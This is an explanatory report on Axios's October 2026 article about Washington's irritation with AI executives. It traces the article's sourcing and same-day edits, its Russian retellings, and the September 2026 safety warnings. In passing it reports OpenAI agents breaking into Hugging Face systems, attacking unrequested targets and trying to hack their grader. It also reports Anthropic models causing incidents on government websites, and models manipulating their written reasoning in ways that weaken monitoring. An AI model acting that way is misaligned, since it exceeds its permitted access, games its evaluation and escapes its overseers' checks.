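# Axios's October 2026 report that Washington sees AI leaders and their warnings as a political liability

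## What Axios reported and who said it

On 24 October 2026 the American news site Axios published *Washington's message to AI execs*, a short article by its reporter Maria Curi. Curi (2026) wrote that the chief executives and senior officers of the companies that build the most capable AI were becoming a "monumental political liability", and attributed that judgment to lawmakers and White House advisers. Nearly all of Curi's examples concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

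Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He led research at OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Both men have promised great benefits from AI and warned of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe.

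### The setting in October 2026

Curi's article came out ten days before the 3 November midterm elections, which decide the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Gold wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026) that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress, even though the White House had just welcomed them warmly.

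Anthropic was also preparing its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI had postponed its own until 2027, according to an opinion piece, National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* (2026). Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* that Anthropic's IPO papers read like those of a company rightly worried about its regulatory future. Trading began on 19 November, after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

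Congress had passed no general law on AI, but California and some other states had passed their own. The Trump administration wanted Congress to preempt state rules, meaning to pass a federal law that overrides them. Efforts at preemption had repeatedly failed by April 2026, when Axios published *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. In September the heads of technology companies were themselves asking for regulation, but neither President Trump nor Congress hurried to provide it, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

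The administration preferred voluntary rules for companies. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, described how it reached that position in an early October letter, which 李 summarized for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*. In May 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan that required frontier models to undergo a 60-day government evaluation and then a 75-day trial with a limited group of users. The government could have blocked a model whose risks it found unacceptable. Executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, the senators wrote, citing press reports, and the administration made the plan voluntary and narrower. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI then reportedly took their own concerns to Trump. The testing window shrank from 90 days to 30, and Trump signed the reduced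 plan as an executive order in June.

On 29 September Trump and a group of executives signed another voluntary accord at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The main promises were internal controls, an outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' findings, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). (An outside body that tests a company's models and safety practices is usually called an independent evaluator.) The signatories acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps" later. Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies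 would be "policing each other".

That same day Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some Republicans adopted the new term, so it appears in quotations. It is also in the name of the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, the task force that deals with AI companies for the administration, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other officials in charge include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names both men as its heads.

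### The complaints and the replies

Curi began by saying that even officials and lawmakers who favor AI wish founders would behave like the heads of other major industries and "shut up and just build their products", safely. Curi also wrote that AI leaders were turning a complicated debate about regulation into "an impossible moral panic" by putting "digital sentience and global catastrophe" at the center of the conversation. Curi quoted nobody in support of either claim.

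Lawmakers told Curi that the executives' message alternates between prosperity and doom, sometimes in the same public appearance. Lawmakers and regulators added that these shifts make politics less stable when the public backlash against AI is already powerful. But a few lines earlier, Curi wrote that industry leaders were "constantly warning" of existential dangers when they should have been persuading Americans of the benefits. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because executives who alternate between prosperity and doom do make the case for AI some of the time, even if they then undercut it. Some warnings are also legally required. Direct Message News pointed out that Anthropic had to describe existential risks in its prospectus because securities law obliges a company to tell buyers what could go wrong.

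Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, told Axios that AI companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces in trying to sell the value of this" and that he could hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". He was criticizing how the companies sell AI, and he took for granted that it has value.

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, told Axios that CEOs like Altman were asking the world to accept some bad things for the technology's benefits. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," Khanna said. Altman had made the remark in an interview with Politico's *Decoded* when asked how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on safety, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026). Khanna left out that Altman rejected catastrophic risks and any loss of control, which Sunil (2026) reported in *Sam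 Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*. The omission makes Altman sound more reckless than he was, but Khanna's main point was about who decides which risks are acceptable, and Altman's rejection of catastrophic risks doesn't settle that question.

Curi then quoted a letter that Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, sent to Amodei on 5 October. "Your instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse," Moreno wrote. He also complained of "panic-inducing commentary".

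According to Curi, Democrats had watched AI leaders grow close to Trump and saw a chance of "an easy political win" in the industry's gaffes. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut told Axios that Americans "hate that Donald Trump is cozying up to tech billionaires" while AI threatens their jobs. Murphy wanted Democrats to campaign on the industry's political money and its data centers, and to "go on offense to protect workers and kids".

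Curi complained that Anthropic and OpenAI habitually put out bad news on Friday nights and important blog posts at weekends. Regulators, Curi wrote, could not tell whether the companies were deliberately trying to correct damaging stories quietly before their IPOs or whether inexperienced teams were struggling with Washington. The IPO explanation fits Anthropic, which was weeks from its IPO, better than OpenAI, which had postponed its own. Inexperience is a poor explanation for both, because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, is a longtime political operative, and Sarah Heck, who heads public policy at Anthropic, worked at the National Security Council under President Obama, as Axios had reported in April. One unnamed source, citing conversations with congressional offices, said that after the weekend posts everybody wakes up on Monday and says "these guys are awful, we've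 had enough".

Administration officials had a more specific grievance against Anthropic. Amodei had attended the White House meeting on 29 September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents (events in which a model acts on real outside systems in ways its developer did not intend) affecting government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Axios. Curi reported that Anthropic said it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and that it was working with the SI Force on a process for reporting incidents. Curi added that AI companies don't find the administration's existing process straightforward and want more clarity.

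The officials' other grievance was a draft AI safety bill from Anthropic. The draft included preemption, which the company had broadly opposed, and its definition of a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths drew a backlash. A senior Anthropic policy official then backed away from parts of the bill, which Curi wrote increased distrust in Washington. Anthropic replied that it opposes preemption unless rigorous federal rules are in place. Curi also cited Politico's finding that landmark laws in California and elsewhere define AI catastrophes in terms of deaths. That weakens the charge that the threshold was unusual, but not the charge that the company publicly changed its position.

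Curi reported that OpenAI's legislative strategy had "raised eyebrows" in Congress and state legislatures, and that both companies were targets of a developing FTC investigation. The only critic named on OpenAI's strategy was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member and computer scientist. Responding on LinkedIn to a blog post by Lehane, Bores said that OpenAI's policy proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had engaged with both parties, the administration and statehouses, and was "talking with people around the country" about AI's benefits. Curi judged that these efforts had so far failed and pointed to a poll in which most Americans called AI bad for society. The article ended by advising AI chief executives to "do less."

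### Who made each claim

The article mixes on-the-record quotations, older documents, anonymous remarks and the reporter's own summary. The table separates them.

| Source | How the words reached Axios | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. John Curtis (R-Utah) | Spoke to Axios | The industry sells AI badly and is out of touch with ordinary Americans |
| Rep. Ro Khanna (D-Calif.) | Spoke to Axios | CEOs ask the world to accept harm; billionaires can't be trusted with decisions about safety |
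| Sen. Chris Murphy (D-Conn.) | Spoke to Axios | Americans resent Trump's closeness to tech billionaires; Democrats should campaign on it |
| Sen. Bernie Moreno (R-Ohio) | Letter to Amodei, 5 October | Amodei's commentary spreads panic |
| Alex Bores (D), New York State Assembly | Comment on LinkedIn | OpenAI's proposals are vague, and its aim is to block state regulation |
| Unnamed lawmakers and White House advisers | Told Axios; no direct quotation | AI leaders are becoming a "monumental political liability" |
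| Unnamed lawmakers and regulators | Summarized by Curi | The message alternates between prosperity and doom; this adds to political instability |
| One unnamed source | Quoted, citing talks with congressional offices | Weekend announcements leave people fed up with the companies |
| One unnamed official | Quoted | Anthropic was "hiding the ball" about the incidents |
| Anthropic | Company's position, summarized by Curi | It briefed officials once reviews were complete; it accepts preemption only alongside rigorous federal rules |
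| OpenAI spokesperson, unnamed | Partly quoted | The company engages with both parties and the states, and talks to the public about benefits |
| Curi, on how AI leaders talk | Reporter's own voice | Even pro-AI officials wish founders would shut up; leaders constantly warn and are creating a "moral panic"; they should do less |
| Curi, on the companies' conduct | Reporter's own voice | Friday-night and weekend announcements are habitual; Anthropic's bill added to the confusion and its retreat bred distrust; OpenAI's lobbying raised eyebrows |
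| Curi, on what others think | Reporter's own voice | Many Democrats see an opening in AI gaffes; regulators wonder whether the timing of announcements is deliberate; administration officials are unhappy with Anthropic |

The "shut up" in the headline is Axios's wording for a wish that Curi attributed to officials and lawmakers in general. None of the five named critics asked AI leaders to be quiet. Curtis wanted the industry to sell its product better. Moreno came closest to the headline, but he wanted Amodei to talk about something else. Stan (2026), in *'Panic-inducing'*, reported that the senator urged more talk of national security and faulted Amodei for not telling Americans how the technology could defend them. Bores wanted OpenAI to be more specific.

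Khanna and Murphy were worried about power, so better messaging would do little to satisfy them. A month before, Khanna had told Axios of a loss of trust in OpenAI. Curi and Fried reported in *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (2026) that the reasons were the company's withdrawal from testifying at a hearing and an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Khanna had proposed "kill switch" legislation and expected to lead a committee after the elections. "We will get them once I'm chair," Khanna said of OpenAI. Warren and Blumenthal wrote to the administration in the same week that Moreno wrote to Amodei, and accused the administration of catering to the interests of technology CEOs. 李 described a similar split between the parties, with Democrats worried about the companies' influence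 and too little regulation, and Trump's camp and some Republicans worried that talk of doom would hold back innovation.

Warnings from inside the companies are useful to critics who want more restraint. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that in late November leading Democrats demanded new restrictions on AI in response to Axios's reporting on safety alarms inside frontier companies. They could hardly have done so if the people raising those alarms had kept quiet. So the bipartisan irritation that Curi described is real in that Republicans and Democrats both complained about the same companies, but the two parties shared no request that Altman or Amodei could meet.

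Murphy is also the only person quoted in the article who names a politician the AI leaders would hurt, and that politician is Trump. The AI leaders were an opportunity for Murphy's own party.

### What the unnamed sources can establish about "Washington"

Political reporters routinely quote people anonymously, and it is often the only way to learn what a White House adviser thinks of a company the president has just praised. Curi's unnamed sources are decent evidence that some people with access to the White House and Congress held this view in October and felt strongly enough to tell a reporter. One official's angry remark about "hiding the ball" is good evidence that at least one person in the administration felt misled. It doesn't establish whether Anthropic hid anything, which depends on when the company knew about the incidents.

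The article doesn't establish how common the view was. Curi didn't give the number of unnamed lawmakers or advisers, and the article names only four of the 535 members of Congress. In the text first published that morning, Curi credited the central judgment to "sources close to the White House and Congress", which could also include a lobbyist or a former aide. The remark about Monday mornings is one person's account of what congressional offices had said. Readers also can't check the unnamed speakers' interests, and officials who were working out incident-reporting rules with Anthropic had some reason to want the company on the defensive.

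Earlier reporting partly supports the complaint. In the September article, people familiar with meetings in Congress told Curi and Fried that lawmakers of both parties were frustrated with companies that welcomed regulation in general but gave little help with the details. Since Curi wrote both articles, some of the sources may be the same, so I'd count this more as a sign that the complaint had lasted a month than as independent confirmation. An unnamed senior Democratic aide in the September article called OpenAI easy to reach and honest about its disagreements, but described the industry as a whole as slow and indecisive on regulation. Apart from the companies themselves, nobody quoted in the October article is as favorable to either company.

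"Washington" here covers two Republicans who dislike the message, two Democrats who distrust the industry, officials annoyed about one disclosure, and Bores, a New York state legislator. It also includes the president, who told reporters on 29 September that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" from the companies. The day before, Gold (2026) predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the technology executives visiting the capital that week were more likely to be celebrated than reprimanded.

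## How the report was quoted in the United States and abroad

Axios revised the article on the day it was published, and the two English versions differ on points that other outlets later quoted. Curi's first version went up at 5:15 a.m. Washington time on Saturday, 24 October. A copy from 5:54 a.m. described AI leaders as becoming "a political liability". By early afternoon, Axios had changed the wording to call the liability "monumental".

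### What Axios changed

The new adjective came with a new attribution. The vague "sources close to the White House and Congress" became lawmakers and White House advisers, which is a firmer claim. Axios may have persuaded more people to talk that morning, but it seems more likely that an editor asked Curi to describe the existing sources more precisely.

The next sentence changed more. In the first text, "lawmakers, hill staffers and Washington insiders in both parties" wished that AI founders would "put a sock in it". In Curi's revised text, "even pro-AI government officials and lawmakers" wished that they would "shut up". The headline, above a drawing of an AI sparkle symbol with a zipper for a mouth, had included "please shut up" from the start, so only the body of the article became blunter.

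That edit removed the article's only explicit statement that the wish for silence was bipartisan. The revised sentence says instead that even AI's friends in government are fed up. Accounts that attribute the complaint to congressional staff, or to insiders in both parties, follow the early text, while those that quote "monumental" follow the later one.

Several smaller edits were corrections. The revised version called Chris Lehane OpenAI's chief global affairs officer instead of its "chief lobbyist". It added the party and profession of Alex Bores, OpenAI's critic in the New York legislature. The first version had linked his criticism to Lehane's own post, and the revised one linked to the comment itself so that readers could check it. One edit made the article less specific. It replaced "Head of Public Affairs" with "a top Anthropic public policy official" as the description of the person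 who had retreated from parts of the company's draft bill.

Axios also added the sentence with Anthropic's condition for accepting preemption. Without it, the first version had made the company appear to contradict itself. The editor's note at the foot of the revised article mentions only this addition, as "more detail on Anthropic's policy views". It leaves out that Axios had described its sources differently a few hours earlier. News sites often sharpen an opening without announcing it, though, and none of the edits reversed a fact.

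The exact hour of the rewrite is uncertain because the revised page lists its last modification at 9:27 a.m. but its publication at 12:32 p.m.

Both times are earlier than the main American pickup, Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026), which was posted at 1:27 p.m. Political Wire is a reader-supported political news site founded by Taegan Goddard. The post consists of three passages copied accurately from Axios's revised text, without comment, so its stronger wording is Axios's.

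However, the first passage stops just before Curi's attribution to lawmakers and White House advisers. Political Wire instead writes "Axios reports", which makes the liability line read like Axios's own verdict. The post also leaves out all five named critics and both companies' replies.

### Where "colossal" came from

The word "colossal" comes from the Russian coverage and appears in neither English text nor Political Wire's excerpt. The business daily Kommersant published a four-paragraph summary, *Axios* (2026), at 7:07 a.m. Moscow time on 25 October. Its full headline translates as "Axios: Washington is tired of AI industry leaders' apocalyptic forecasts". According to the summary, lawmakers and White House representatives consider the companies' actions and statements «колоссальной политической обузой» (a colossal political burden).

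That is a good translation. *Обуза* means a burden that someone is stuck with, which is close to what "liability" means in politics. *Колоссальный* is also a more natural choice than the Russian cognate of "monumental", which mostly describes buildings and large works of art. So an English reader who sees "colossal political liability" is probably reading Axios's "monumental" after it was translated into Russian and back.

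This is an inference from the wording and the order of publication. The revised article and Political Wire both use "monumental", and Kommersant's summary came more than ten hours after Political Wire's post. Axios could still have used "colossal" in a short-lived version between the two that survive.

Kommersant put the liability phrase in quotation marks as the officials' opinion, but Axios had been paraphrasing. A Russian reader would reasonably suppose that somebody in Washington had used those words. This is more misleading than the change of adjective, since the two adjectives are about equally strong.

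### What the Russian versions kept and dropped

Two more Russian outlets, Vesti and Life.ru, used the same phrase at 1:39 p.m. Moscow time that day. Maria Feshchuk's version for Vesti, *Axios* (Feshchuk, 2026), had almost the same headline as Kommersant's. Life.ru's *От процветания до апокалипсиса* (2026), or "From prosperity to apocalypse", covered Washington's irritation with OpenAI, and its editors illustrated it with a picture they had made in ChatGPT.

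| In Axios's revised text | Kommersant | Vesti (Feshchuk) | Life.ru |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaders are "becoming a monumental political liability" | Their actions and statements are a "colossal political burden" | Their actions and statements are becoming one "for the US authorities" | Their statements and actions are a "colossal political burden" |
| Five named critics | None named | None named | None named |
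| Curi's remark that leaders constantly warn of existential dangers | Politicians' complaint | Politicians' complaint | Merged with the complaint about mixed messages |
| One official says Anthropic was "hiding the ball" | Concealment, as fact | Concealment, "according to Axios" | The administration believes Anthropic hid information deliberately |
| Anthropic says it briefed officials after its reviews | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
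| Anthropic's condition for accepting preemption | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| OpenAI says it engages with both parties and the public | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Many Democrats see a political opportunity | Democrats are already using it for attacks | Democrats are already using it for attacks | Democrats are already using it for criticism |
| A developing FTC investigation | Kept, with a reason added | Dropped | Dropped |
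| "Do less", as Curi's closing advice | Officials' recommendation to "do and say less" | Dropped | Dropped |

The most serious change concerns Anthropic's late disclosure of the incidents on government websites. Curi writes in the article's own narration that Amodei did not mention them at the September meeting. Only the official who spoke of "hiding the ball" alleged that this was deliberate concealment.

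Kommersant wrote in its summary that Washington also faulted Anthropic for its *утаивание* (concealment) of information about the incidents. This wording attributes the complaint to Washington but presents the concealment as fact. Feshchuk used a synonym, *сокрытие*, and added "according to Axios", which credits Axios with a finding it never made.

Life.ru handled the passage best. It says the administration believes Anthropic deliberately hid information, then gives the company's answer that it notified the authorities after finishing internal reviews. Life.ru attributes one official's view to the whole administration, but readers can at least tell that this is an accusation and that Anthropic has a different account.

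Kommersant also attributed some of Curi's own judgments to politicians, including the remark about constant warnings of existential danger. It presented Curi's closing advice to "do less" as the main recommendation of government representatives, putting it in quotation marks and adding the words "and say". This is a reasonable interpretation of an article headlined "please shut up", but no official in the article made that recommendation.

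In Axios, the complaint about Trump's closeness to technology billionaires came from Senator Murphy, a Democrat. Kommersant dropped this partisan origin and reported that the billionaires' political activity and closeness to Trump irritate "Washington". Feshchuk wrote that they irritate "the US authorities", which would mean that Trump's government was annoyed with people for getting close to Trump. Murphy's advice about what Democrats should do was also reported as what they were already doing.

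Kommersant also broadened the complaint about legislation, writing that members of Congress were agitated by the contradictory legislative initiatives of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi had called only Anthropic's advocacy "topsy-turvy", and nobody in Axios had accused OpenAI of contradicting itself on legislation.

Kommersant and Life.ru also added context. Kommersant explained that the FTC was preparing its investigation because of the potential dangers of the companies' products, and linked to a CNBC article from 30 September. Life.ru ended by reminding readers that Trump had opposed tighter state control of AI and had singled out Amodei for criticism. Trump had argued that a slowdown would mainly benefit China. Curi hadn't mentioned this background, which may help explain why an administration official might be hostile to Anthropic.

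Kommersant, Vesti and Life.ru all use the phrase «колоссальной политической обузой», but they probably didn't each translate it independently. Vesti's version looks like a rewrite of Kommersant's, because the points come in the same order, the headlines differ by a few words, and the passage about Democrats attacking the White House is nearly identical. Life.ru may have borrowed the phrase too, but it must have had another source for the rest, because it includes Anthropic's reply, which Kommersant doesn't.

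InoSMI, a site that publishes foreign articles in Russian, belongs to the state media group Rossiya Segodnya. It ran the piece at 12:23 p.m. on 25 October as InoSMI's *Просто заткнитесь* (2026), "Just shut up". The full headline continues: "AI has become a threat to politicians. The scandals can no longer be hidden." This version drops Axios's "please", makes AI itself the threat instead of the people who run AI companies, and adds a sentence about scandals that matches nothing in Curi's article. The summary underneath is milder than the original, with AI executives described as "a real problem" for politicians. The page's browser-tab title is also closer to Axios's: "Washington's signal to the heads of AI companies: just shut up".

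Haste and compression explain most of the changes in the Russian coverage. A writer who has to fit a long article into a few paragraphs cuts names, replies and attributions first, and Political Wire's excerpt, which wasn't translated, lost the same things. InoSMI's headline is harder to excuse in this way, because its editors added a claim. Russian state messaging is a weaker explanation for the harsher wording, although the state has a hand in several of these outlets. The state broadcaster VGTRK publishes Vesti, and Life.ru carries a notice that it operates with financial support from Russia's Ministry of Digital Development. But only Life.ru printed Anthropic's reply, and Kommersant, a commercial newspaper that the billionaire Alisher Usmanov bought in 2006, stated the concealment as fact hours before Vesti did.

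### The two dates

Accounts of the story date it to either 24 or 25 October. Axios published it on the 24th, and most of the Russian versions appeared on the morning of the 25th. Time zones explain little of the gap, because Kommersant's summary went up at 12:07 a.m. Washington time, when it was Sunday the 25th in both Washington and Moscow.

The magazine Profile had the story on its site by 2:19 p.m. Moscow time (7:19 a.m. in Washington) on the 24th, about two hours after Axios published. That is earlier than either time stamp on the revised Axios page, so Sukhorukov (2026) was probably working from the first version, which included "put a sock in it" but not "monumental". His headline, *В Вашингтоне хотят, чтобы главы ИИ-компаний поменьше говорили* ("In Washington they want the heads of AI companies to talk a bit less"), is much gentler than the others. His summary describes growing irritation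 in the American political establishment at the executives' alarmism, and attributes this account to Axios's sources.

Outside Russia the article seems to have attracted little foreign attention. The five Russian versions appeared within about 25 hours of the original, and all credit Axios. Kommersant, Vesti and Life.ru cite no Washington sources of their own for the complaints, so the foreign coverage adds no evidence about how many lawmakers or officials held the view Curi reported.

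## The September 2026 warnings and the promises made beside them

Curi's complaint about mixed messages mainly concerns what AI leaders said in the autumn of 2026, but the White House had objected to their tone months earlier. In March, David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, said on the *All-In Podcast* that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*.

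At that point the frightening remarks were mostly about jobs. Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out large numbers of white-collar jobs, and had said he couldn't rule out that Claude was conscious. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, had predicted that AI would cost highly educated voters economic and political power. Axios suggested a commercial motive, since an executive who describes AI as immensely powerful and dangerous implies that only a few companies can build it safely, which appeals to investors even if it alarms customers. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called the talk "part fundraising". Paul Keary, head of the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives described their warnings as genuine concern.

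In April, Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked for calmer language. The week before, a man had allegedly thrown a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home, and the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would drive humanity extinct. Lehane said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences, according to *AI companies 'need to do a much better job' talking about AI* (Angelo, 2026). He criticized both people who promise a life of leisure in beachside homes and "doomers" with a dark view of humanity, and said the industry had to explain why AI would be good for families. In October, Curi reported that Washington wanted something similar. But within five months of Lehane's remarks, OpenAI's chief scientist had published a long warning.

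### The warnings from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that in the days around the launch OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

On Sunday 6 September OpenAI published two posts about AI that helps build AI. The first was mostly good news for the company. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, now did much of that work. OpenAI wrote that people still set the research priorities. More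 than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully in four to eight hours had needed a human to step in at least once.

In the second post, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained why this progress worried him. He expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of developing their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, one of the main ways of checking on the models is getting weaker.

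That check is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalize the reasoning itself during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki wrote that the company can rely on this check less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter even when they write none of it down.

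Pachocki concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.) He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

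In the same essay, Pachocki also wrote of his "deep hope and appreciation" for the benefits of further progress. He thought aligned AI could develop new therapies and "bring about broad material abundance", and he wrote that Astra was significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But he said he had concentrated on the dangers of the next few years because he considered them by far the most urgent.

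On Tuesday 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. The same day, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, said he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked there for four months and gave up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Coxon wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

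Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. His own estimate was a greater than 10% risk of AI wiping out humanity in the coming ten years. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

These statements differ in their time frames and in whose views they express. Coxon was reporting what AI developers thought could happen by the "end of the decade," which was only three or four years away. Hubinger gave a personal numerical estimate covering ten years. Neither man was stating Anthropic's official forecast.

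The fundraising explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He gave up a stake in a company that was preparing to go public, and accused it of recklessness as he left. His departure is good evidence that some people who build frontier models sincerely fear them. It's much weaker evidence that they are right about the odds, because nobody has a reliable way to measure the risk.

### What Congress did with the warnings

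Solender counted dozens of members of Congress who asked for action within three days, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. Reuters judged the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from company staff, in a story BNN Bloomberg ran as *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

Lawmakers' proposals varied widely. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that a human could activate. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" that would still let AI flourish.

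Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, another Republican, said he was working on legislation with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The effort predated Coxon's post, since Thune had told Reuters in July that it had long been under way.

Little of this could happen quickly. The House had four more days in session before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers. Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated" and blamed Johnson for the inaction.

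The top Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. This is an early, first-hand example of the irritation Curi reported six weeks later. But the same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI and agreed that Congress needed to understand the subject better. Many of the other lawmakers were using the warnings as their reason to act.

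### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei joined in on Saturday 12 September with a 3,800-word essay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) began with the promises, writing that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", speed up economic growth and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". He mentioned his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and his own early-stage cancer.

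The first page contains both promises of prosperity and warnings of disaster. The second paragraph is about loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. The fourth includes a sentence he set in bold: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that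 milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't asked for a slowdown in 2023, when other people did. He argued that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, so extra time would have helped little. By 2026, he thought, the models were capable enough to study, and even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

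His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
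3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He was blunter the next day on CBS's *Sunday Morning*, telling Jo Ling Kent "We need to slow down" and accusing the industry of having lied about the risks "for too long", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Axios wrote in December that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed the call for a slower pace. In a second essay in November, Amodei turned the plan into legislative proposals.

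### Trump's answer and the "Golden Age"

The administration had rejected a slowdown before Amodei asked for one. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, nothing else would matter. Bessent was arguing against America pausing alone, and someone who fully accepts Hubinger's warning could still agree with him. Amodei partly answers this argument in his essay, since he wanted coordination that would preserve the American lead and, eventually, agreements with authoritarian governments. Bessent would presumably reply that China won't keep such an agreement, and Amodei conceded that verification is difficult.

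Trump went further and denied there was a problem. In three posts on Truth Social on Monday 14 September, he called the campaign against AI and data centers a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over the companies. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and told readers not to "kill the Golden Goose". He was due to receive the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House that Thursday.

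Trump responded by attacking the motives of the people who made the warnings and treating the warnings as part of a contest with China. He did not address the technical claims. If his advisers found Amodei a burden that autumn, one reason may be that the president had already publicly rejected what Amodei was asking for.

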